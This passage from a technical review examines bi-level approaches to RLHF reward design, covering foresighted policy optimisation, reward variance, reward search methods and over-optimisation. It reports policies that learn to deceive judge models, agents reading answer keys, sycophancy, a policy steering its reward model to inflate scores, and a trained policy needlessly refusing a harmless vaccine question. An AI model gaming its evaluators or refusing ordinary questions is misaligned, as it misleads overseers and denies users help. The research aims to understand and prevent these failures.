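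They also prove that in a simple version of iterative RLHF, the reward model can never change direction. The policy outputs a single point y, chosen to maximize the reward model's score, w·y, minus a penalty of (β/2)·|y|². This gives y = w/β, which lies in the same direction as w. The reward model then learns from this one point, and each update moves w by some multiple of y, so w keeps its original direction even if the true best point lies elsewhere. Under the proof's conditions, the policy also overshoots the best point along that direction. The proof assumes the policy never explores, because data from other directions would turn w.

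Larger simulations suggest collapse is not the usual outcome. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. In the first round, pushing the policy far from its starting point eventually drove its true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at that distance, as long as every round restarted from the original policy. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gains diminished after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

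But Wolf and colleagues also found that training got stuck when each round continued from the previous policy. An over-optimised policy was hard to repair, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting the policy gives up some progress but prevents early mistakes from accumulating.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term back to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight γ. They give three versions. For a reward model that learns from ratings, the corrections are:

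| Version | Correction to an answer's score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | g·I(y) | true utilities and an inverse Hessian |
| Relaxed | −(r(y) − U(y))·‖∇r(y)‖² | true utilities |
| Lookahead | newest score of y − previous score of y | two successive reward models |

The exact version takes too much computation for a large reward model because it involves the inverse Hessian. The relaxed version replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. It lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones.

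The lookahead version instead estimates the error from the last refit. If the refit lowered an answer's score from 3.0 to 2.8, the answer was probably overrated and may still be, so the correction is −0.2 times γ. Once the reward model stops changing, the correction is zero, even if the model is too crude to score some answers correctly.

For comparisons, both approximate versions replace r(y) − U(y) with the reward model's overconfidence, which is its predicted probability that people prefer y to a reference answer, minus the true probability. The relaxed version needs the true probability for every answer it corrects, while the lookahead version estimates the overconfidence from the last two reward models.

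The relaxed version has an advantage that comes from information, whether or not steering matters. With w = γ·‖∇r(y)‖², the corrected score is

r(y) − w·( r(y) − U(y) ) = (1 − w)·r(y) + w·U(y)

For w between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the learned score and the true utility. At w = 1, the policy trains directly on the true utility. An experiment that compares relaxed FPO with standard RLHF therefore also compares a policy with access to the true objective to one without it.

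### A toy problem in ten dimensions

In the first main experiment, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space. True utility is 10 at a target point and falls off in a bell shape around it. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and it trains on the 50 most recent samples. After each refit, the policy takes 15 training steps.

Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the target and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO settled close to it. Gauthier and colleagues repeated this with five random seeds. Relaxed FPO uses the true utility, so its success shows that the correction can work, but not that a developer without access to that utility could achieve the same result.

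Changes to the reward model also helped without any correction. With hidden layers of 256 units, standard iterative RLHF largely avoided collapse. Increasing the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping all past samples brought the policy near the target. So collapse was more likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true utility, and when it was no longer trained on old data. Larger reward models and a complete record of comparisons also improved results in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues.

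### Llama and TruthfulQA

The second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller network in which only the final scoring layer was trained. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preferences.

In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. Standard RLHF selected the answer with the highest reward, and FPO selected the one with the highest corrected reward. The policy then trained to imitate the selected answer, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer from the frozen Llama.

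Afterwards, each trained policy answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being shown which method had produced them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
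| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version's lead is too large to be explained by which questions happened to be in the test. But the relaxed version had the frozen Llama's preferences for all eight candidates when it chose among them, while standard RLHF received a preference only for the answer it had already chosen. The experiment did not include a policy that simply imitated the frozen Llama's top choice of the eight, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this extra information.

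The lookahead version is the fairer comparison, since it uses no more preferences than standard RLHF. It correctly identified whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident in about 93% of cases, and the correction changed the selected answer in 224 of the 500 rounds. But its advantage on TruthfulQA is small. Its win rate falls to 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether lookahead FPO is better. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it is worse, gives 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so neither test accounts for variation between runs.

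The source of the preferences is another reason for doubt, because the frozen Llama gave higher scores to text it was likely to write itself, without judging whether the answers were true or helpful. Relaxed FPO may therefore have won partly by keeping the policy close to the original model. Gauthier and colleagues compared the three trained policies only with one another, so we can't tell from their results whether any of them improved on the original.

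Relaxed FPO also tended to decline questions. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify a person's DNA, the standard policy correctly answered that none do, while the relaxed one replied that it couldn't provide information. The judge was instructed to penalise confident false statements, which may have favoured such refusals. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

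### Can the policy gain by raising its own scores?

A policy that anticipates its effect on the reward model could learn to make future scores more accurate, or just higher. Gauthier and colleagues describe the leader's policy as "naturally self-correcting", but also note that answers get a bonus if they push the reward model towards overrating them. Whether the correction favours true quality depends on how the reward model learns.

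It does so in one important case. Suppose the reward model fits accurate ratings of the policy's own answers by squared error, trains to completion, and can add a constant to all its scores without a regularisation penalty. At the best fit, its errors must average zero, because otherwise shifting every score by the average error would improve the fit. The policy's average score therefore equals its average true utility:

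E[ r(y) ] = E[ U(y) ]

The leader then maximises true utility minus the KL penalty, and it cannot gain by inflating its scores. This holds no matter how crude the reward model is, as in the example with a single score.

Without these conditions, the exact correction can have the wrong sign. For squared error, it equals

( U(y) − r(y) )·k(y), where k(y) = g·H⁻¹·∇r(y)

The factor k(y) measures how much the policy's average score would rise if training pushed up the score of answer y. With a linear reward model that meets the conditions above, k(y) is 1 for every answer, and the effective reward is exactly U(y). In other cases, k(y) can be negative. An overrated answer then gets a bonus, because training the reward model to score it lower would raise the scores of other answers. The relaxed version replaces k(y) with ‖∇r(y)‖², which is never negative, so it avoids this problem but no longer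 follows the exact derivative.

Comparisons also leave the general level of scores undetermined, because they reveal only differences between answers. For example, suppose a reward model gives x points per paragraph. Half the prompts are questions, and the other half ask for essays. The essays are always ten paragraphs long, so comparing them gives no information about x. For questions, the policy can give a two-paragraph answer that is worth 2 more than a refusal, or a one-paragraph answer that is worth 1.6 more. People compare its answer with a refusal, which counts as zero paragraphs.

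| Answer to questions | True advantage over refusal | x after refitting | Score on questions | Score on essays | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| One paragraph | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 16 | 8.8 |

If we ignore the KL penalty, the policy, as leader, chooses the one-paragraph answer, although people prefer the two-paragraph one. Choosing the shorter answer causes the reward model to assign a higher score to each paragraph, which raises the score of every essay without improving any of them. Standard iterative RLHF would correctly choose the two-paragraph answer here, because two paragraphs score higher than one whenever x is positive.

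Developers could remove this incentive by counting only how far each answer scores above the reference answer to the same prompt. The essays would then contribute nothing, and the averages would be 1 for the two-paragraph answer and 0.8 for the other. The pairwise objective in Gauthier and colleagues uses the raw score instead. Relaxed FPO with γ = 1 would still choose the two-paragraph answer, because its correction ignores the effect on essays.

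Even an ideal correction is limited by the quality of the labels, and it ignores any effect of the policy on what people want. Standard RLHF at least does not directly train the policy to influence its future scores, whereas FPO deliberately does.

### What strong convexity leaves out

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy has exactly one best-fitting reward model, which changes smoothly as the policy's answers change. A large neural network can have many reward models that fit the same answers equally well but score new answers differently. Which one training finds depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and when training stops. The function x*(θ) does not include these factors, so it gives the policy no information about which errors the next reward model will make.

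The Llama experiment trained only the reward model's final layer, which makes the preference loss convex and avoids much of this difficulty. But freezing the other layers limits the reward model's capacity, and the toy problem suggests that this makes collapse more likely. The correction might matter less for a fully trained reward model, but the theory would also describe that model less accurately.

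Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points during training in the toy problem, and it failed at every one. The Hessian always had a negative eigenvalue, so the reward model was not at a minimum of its loss, and the formula for its response did not strictly apply. The policy updates from the inverse-Hessian formula and the relaxed formula pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This suggests that the relaxed formula, which takes less computation, is a good substitute for the inverse-Hessian formula in this problem, but it doesn't establish that either one predicts how the reward model will change. Researchers could test that by giving a few answers more weight, retraining the reward model and comparing its new scores with the predictions.

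## Where has the bi-level view helped in fine-tuning language models, and where does it break down?

The bi-level algorithms described so far have given language models modest gains, and it is hard to tell what caused them. SAIL's higher win rates may come mostly from newly generated answers, and foresighted policy optimisation won narrowly when it had no extra information. Zeng and colleagues tested their method on a four-layer model that writes tweets. Judging a reward by the policy it trains has better support from research on ordinary RLHF and from methods that try out different rewards.

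### An accurate reward can be a poor teacher

Developers usually assess a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy alone does not determine how well a policy learns. Learning also depends on the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers spread around their average:

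E[ ( r(y) − average score )² ], where the current policy produces y

If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, training gets little signal, even when the scores rank the answers correctly.

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often and answer C once in a thousand times. Their true values are 1, 0 and −1. An accurate reward gives them 0.3, 0 and −2.7, and an inaccurate one gives them 1, 0 and 3, so both span a range of 3. The accurate reward ranks every pair correctly, but its variance is only 0.03 because most of its range lies between B and C, and the policy hardly ever gives C. The inaccurate reward ranks C highest, but its variance is 0.26 because the gap between A and B is 1 instead of 0.3.

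In an idealised form of training, an answer's probability after an amount of training t is its starting probability times exp(t·reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This is also the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t.) The average true value of the policy's answers then changes as follows:

| Amount of training t | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
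| 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | −1.00 |

The inaccurate reward is the better teacher at first because it quickly makes A more common than B. With more training, C takes over.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified policy that can adjust each answer's probability separately, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, because the same reward can separate one policy's usual answers well and another's badly.

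In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a published reward model as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to data that differed in the share of prompts with pairs of the policy's own answers, from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same scale. The table leaves out two of the five fitted models.

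| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted, 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Fitted, 0% own answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with shrunken differences raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one fitted reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The rise in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with average accuracy, and 0.94 with a measure that combined the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance.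 The fitted model's advantage faded with time, since the true reward levelled off sooner under a fitted reward model and could fall.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but this gain did not carry over to the true reward.

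These results support Singh and colleagues' version of the bi-level view, which scores a reward by what a limited learner achieves with it. They don't support the version in which the lower level is solved exactly, where no reward can beat the true one. They also suggest a check that takes little compute. Before training, developers can sample several answers per prompt from the current policy, score them with the reward model, and reject the model if the scores are nearly equal.

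### Choosing reward weights by trial

An outer loop without gradients treats training as a black box. It picks a reward, trains a policy on it, and uses the policy's score to pick the next reward. In fine-tuning, a reward model normally gives one score at the end of an answer, so the training algorithm has to infer which tokens, or word fragments, contributed to it. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of outer loop to divide the reward among the tokens.

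Koo and colleagues use explanation methods to estimate each token's contribution to the reward model's score. One, SHAP, hides parts of the text and records how the score changes. In their example, "I like apples" gets a score of 2.1. Adding "apples" raises the score by 1.0 when only "I" is visible, and by 1.2 when only "like", both words or neither word is visible. The credit for "apples" is a weighted average of these increases, 1.17. The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 0.32 for "I", and the three credits add up to the full score, apart from rounding. A second method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the scores of partly hidden texts. A third signal is the reward model's attention, its internal weighting of the tokens.

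The upper level chooses how much weight to give each method's division of the score and how much to leave for the undivided score. Koo and colleagues write their method as potential-based shaping. The best policy therefore stays the same as long as the tokens' rewards add up to the original score, so any benefit has to come from faster or steadier learning.

Koo and colleagues chose the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the score of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is, and the method then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. They ran 25 trials of 80 training examples each. The first five used weights spread evenly over the possible range, and they used the statistical model to choose the weights for the other 20. They then did a full training run with the best weights.

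The table shows some results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Each policy's win rate is against the model before RLHF, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Reward | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
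| Attention, fixed weights | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| LIME, fixed weights | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% | 7.28 |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% | 7.59 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |
| All three, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% | 7.38 |

Tuning SHAP and LIME together gave the highest scores on both datasets and clearly higher win rates than using only the single score at the end. The benefit of tuning is less consistent. On UltraFeedback, tuned LIME had a lower win rate than LIME with fixed weights, and SHAP without tuning had the best MT-Bench result. Adding attention as a third signal worsened the results, although the search could have given it a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that 25 trials were probably too few for the larger search.

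The upper objective was the average score on validation prompts from the same reward model that trained the policy. This can detect slow learning or a failure to generalise to new prompts, but not an answer that the reward model overrates, because both levels use that model's scores.

### Eureka and its successors

Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) searches over reward programs. A language model writes code for a reward, an agent trains on it, and the language model rewrites the code based on the results. *EvoNav* (2026) applies this approach to robot navigation with fewer training runs. It first screens reward programs using correlation scores that take little compute, then trains policies on those that remain.

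The language model that proposes rewards in Eureka never changes, so it learns from earlier trials only through its prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the proposer as well. Their method, DERL, uses a language model with half a billion parameters that writes a formula φ for combining a few ready-made signals. A second model, the policy, trains on that formula, and its success rate v(φ) on validation tasks becomes the proposer's reward. If ψ stands for the proposer's weights, the derivative of its expected success rate is

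E[ v(φ)·∇log π_ψ(φ) ]

The proposer writes eight formulas at a time, and its training makes the ones with above-average results more likely. This training needs only the final success rates, so DERL doesn't have to differentiate through the policy's training. Unlike most methods in this literature, DERL measures the designer's actual goal at the upper level.

For household and science tasks in simulated text worlds, the signals are success at the task and the average quality of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of a run. A rule-based check scores the steps. One formula that DERL found was

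success + (first × middle)/2 − last/3

This formula penalizes well-formed steps late in a run. It does not describe what the designer wants, and the only reason to use it is the policies it produced.

The table gives success rates for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over four runs.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
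|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four signals | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR, designed by hand | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL, new formula each round | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

The last version chooses a new formula several times during training. Its jump from 48% to 98% on familiar science tasks is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that different policies need different rewards. Training with the same formulas in a different order would test this explanation directly.

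Cheng and colleagues also compared three proposers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, giving each the same number of training runs. Over seven rounds, the average accuracy of policies trained on DERL's formulas rose from 75.1% to 78.3%. Average accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.0% with GPT-4o as a Eureka-style proposer, and did not improve with random search either. The final policies scored 79.2% with DERL, 77.2% with GPT-4o and 76.5% with random search. A policy rewarded only for correct answers scored 75.8%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might be a better proposer.

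Much of DERL's early progress comes from avoiding broken formulas. In one search, the average validation score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 in three rounds, mainly because the proposer stopped writing formulas that crashed or penalized success. Ranking the working formulas is harder. DERL wrote one formula three times in the same round, and the resulting policies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. A difference of one or two percentage points between two formulas may therefore be due to chance.

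### Rubrics that change during training

Other recent methods adjust a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model (a language model that scores answers) applies to each answer. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, alternate between training the policy and revising the rubric. For each group of criteria g, they measure how often the current policy fails, L_g, and then update the logarithm of the group's weight by

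η·( L_g − average failure rate )

Fan and Yoon give more weight to criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. They also reword vague criteria, and keep a revision only if it improves the judge's agreement with reference judgments.

MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with a fixed judge. It also made the judge stricter about evidence and added a separate question-answering reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to revising the rubric alone. MetaRubric updates the weight of each criterion based on the policy's current errors, without estimating whether a higher weight would fix them. If the policy cannot learn to meet a criterion, that criterion keeps gaining weight until it reaches the limit. In this respect, the method resembles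 iterative RLHF more than a bi-level search.

*RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that nearly all current answers satisfy with checks for the differences that remain. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. It used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. When policy training and rubric training alternated on a fixed schedule, 27% to 32% of groups had identical scores through step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

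Their own method, RACE, switches to rubric training when too many groups have this problem. It rewards a new rubric for scoring two answers further apart than the old rubric did, in the same order. RACE beat the fixed schedule on all eight tasks in their evaluation. But higher variance helps only if it comes from real differences in quality, and the old rubric's ranking is least reliable when it barely separated the answers. The new rubric gets no outside information about which answer is better.

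### Over-optimisation at both levels

Reward over-optimisation limits what any of these methods can gain from a learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against them. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose in proportion to √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then fell. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that the coefficients of this curve changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, while policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised about equally.

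Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain from M comparisons grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

A larger K therefore helps only up to about log M, and doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Experiments on the dependence on data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold reward. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth proportional to √M fitted much worse, at 80%. Over-optimisation therefore sets in later with more preference data, but the delay grows slowly.

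DPO and related methods merge the two levels but have a similar problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they get worse as the policy moves away from the reference model.

An outer loop would remove over-optimisation if it measured true quality. In practice, developers evaluate a policy after RLHF by its win rate according to people or judge models, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues note. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. An outer loop that selects for high scores therefore selects for all three.

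Suppose 50 candidate rewards produce 50 policies whose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores each policy by its quality plus a bias, which is independent of quality and also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the policy with the highest score will score 3.18 above the mean, but its quality will be only 1.59 above. Choosing by true quality would give a policy 2.25 above the mean. If the bias had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score 5.03 above the mean, but its quality would be only 1.01 above.

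If the errors were random noise instead of bias, a second evaluation would reveal them, because the winner's new score would average only 1.59 above the mean. If the bias is consistent, the same judge would inflate the winner's score again on new prompts. Selection still improves quality in this calculation, but it may not when policies learn to exploit the judge.

Fan and Yoon found such a case when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on health questions. The training judge's scores rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. They then took 1,000 answers that the training judge had marked as meeting a criterion and deleted the content that met it. One judge still marked 82% of the edited answers as meeting the criterion, and a newer judge marked 70%.

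Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how a proxy at the upper level can mislead a designer. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar extent, but they trained very different policies. The gold judge's scores eventually fell for policies trained with the judges that scored immediately and became very high for those trained with the reasoning judges.

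A designer who used the gold judge as the upper objective would have chosen a reasoning judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned a systematic way of deceiving the gold judge, even though its prompt already included instructions against such answers. The same trick worked on a public benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1. There, an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

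Using a different judge at the upper level therefore helps only as far as its errors differ from the training judge's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly uses a stronger judge from another model family, and warns that this judge is not ground truth. A judge can also overfit the examples used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned on 15 code directories agreed with human labels 80% of the time there, but only 52% on the full set of 54 repositories.

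Developers can keep one evaluation out of the search, ideally one in which people read the answers. But if they adjust the reward after seeing its result, that evaluation becomes part of the upper objective, and they need a new one.

### What the outer loop costs

For a language model with a billion parameters, the Hessian in implicit differentiation has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it by standard methods would take around 10²⁷ operations, about 14 million times the computation in one round of DERL's household experiment. Razin and colleagues call natural policy gradient impractical for language models for the same reason, since it also inverts a matrix of this size.

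An iterative method can solve the equations without building the full Hessian. It needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, and each product takes about as much compute as a few ordinary gradients. Penalty methods avoid second derivatives. Training the policy often takes more compute than these calculations, because the policy has to be updated every time the reward changes.

An outer loop that doesn't use gradients has to train a policy for each reward it tries, so a search over 50 rewards needs 50 training runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, with another 32 for the reasoning judge. That is about 7,680 GPU-hours for a policy with at most 8 billion parameters. Fifty such runs would take about 384,000 GPU-hours, or 3,200 GPUs running for five days.

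The compute required limits what the search can adjust. Koo and colleagues tuned at most four weights, and DERL combined four signals. Neither method could set the millions or billions of parameters inside a reward model by trial and error. The upper level can choose how to combine reward models, but producing them still requires ordinary preference fitting.

Designers can save computation by shortening the training runs, sharing them, or doing fewer of them. DERL's search for a single formula took 40 to 128 runs. The version that uses a new formula each round split training into short stages, each continuing from the best policy of the one before. On the household tasks, its 80 short runs used as much computation as eight full ones, and a final full run followed. On GSM8K, trying four formulas per round instead of eight halved the computation for the search without reducing accuracy.

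Short trial runs favour rewards that improve the policy quickly. In the example with answers A, B and C, a designer who compared the two rewards at t = 1 would choose the inaccurate one. A full run to t = 10 with that reward would produce a policy that almost always gives C, the worst answer. Over-optimisation appears late in training, so a short trial can end before it shows. This problem does not arise if the final run is as short as the trials.

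Sharing runs can also distort the comparison. Koo and colleagues continued each trial from the best policy so far, so weights tried later had a better starting point, and a high score in trial 17 partly reflects earlier training. In DERL, all the formulas in a round start from the same policy, so the comparison within that round is fair.

### Tasks with automatic checks

Mathematics and code offer a better upper objective, because a program can compare an answer with the solution or run the code against tests. The designer can measure success on thousands of new problems without a judge. But the same check can serve as the training reward, so designing a separate reward can help only when the learner is limited or the check leaves out some goals.

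Learning is slow when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Suppose it solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight attempts. All eight will fail in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Rewarding partial progress can give failed attempts different scores. This helps explain why DERL gained so much on tasks with many steps, where success alone was a weak signal.

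DERL gained less on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The other signals were a correctly marked final answer, labelled steps, and the right answer appearing anywhere in the text.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 82.6% | 58.8% |
| Correct answer and format | 86.4% | 55.9% |
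| Average of the four signals | 86.5% | 55.8% |
| DERL, one formula | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| DERL, new formula each round | 87.6% | 60.2% |

Adding a format reward by hand produced most of the improvement on GSM8K, but it lowered accuracy on MATH. DERL kept the improvement without that loss. An outer loop is well suited to balancing a reliable check with a few helpful hints, since there are few settings to choose and the result is easy to measure.

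The check must be sound. Tests can miss bugs, and passing them is weak evidence that code is readable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents could read the answer key because they had access to files containing the results of previous evaluations. Replacing reference answers with a judge brings back over-optimisation, even in mathematics. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites an experiment by Zhou in which a judge without the reference answers passed more and more GSM8K solutions while the accuracy of those solutions stayed flat. Judges from other model families made the same mistakes.

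### The manual loop

People have long revised rewards after seeing the behaviour they produce. Cheng and colleagues call the skill involved an "empirical meta-gradient", a sense, learned from past trials, of how changing the reward will change behaviour. OpenAI followed this pattern with a released product when it withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update after seeing how the model behaved.

In this loop, people judge a reward by the policy it trains, but they are not solving a bi-level problem, because they don't fix an upper objective in advance and can change their minds about what counts as success. OpenAI changed several things in the same update, so nobody could tell from the outcome how much each change contributed. The effect of the reward is even harder to isolate when the data or the base model also changes between runs.

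The lack of a fixed objective is also an advantage, because people could treat sycophancy as a problem once they noticed it, whether or not any score included it. Liu and colleagues found the deception by reading the answers, after two automatic judges had rated them highly. A formal outer loop can compare many small changes more consistently than people can, but it cannot detect a problem that its upper objective does not measure.

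The following table lists the conditions under which the bi-level framing helps, adds nothing or misleads.

| Condition | Effect of the framing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training is short, or success is too rare to learn from | Helps | A different reward can teach a limited learner faster than the true one |
| The goal is measurable and the reward has few settings | Helps | Trial runs can compare the settings directly |
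| The upper level uses slower, better evaluation than the reward | Helps | It can catch errors that the reward model makes, if its own errors differ |
| The true reward is available and training is exact | Adds nothing | No other reward can produce a better policy |
| The candidate rewards all have the same best policy and training is exact | Adds nothing | The upper level has nothing to choose between |
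| The reward model is correct and the goal is true reward minus the KL penalty | Adds nothing | Standard RLHF already finds the best policy, if training is exact |
| The upper level uses the same reward model or judge as training | Misleads | Overrated answers raise the score at both levels |
| The upper level measures how predictable people's choices are | Misleads | A worse policy can make choices easier to predict |
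| Trial runs are much shorter than the final run | Misleads | They favour fast rewards and can miss over-optimisation |
| Many candidates compete on a small validation set | Misleads | The winner may owe its score to chance |
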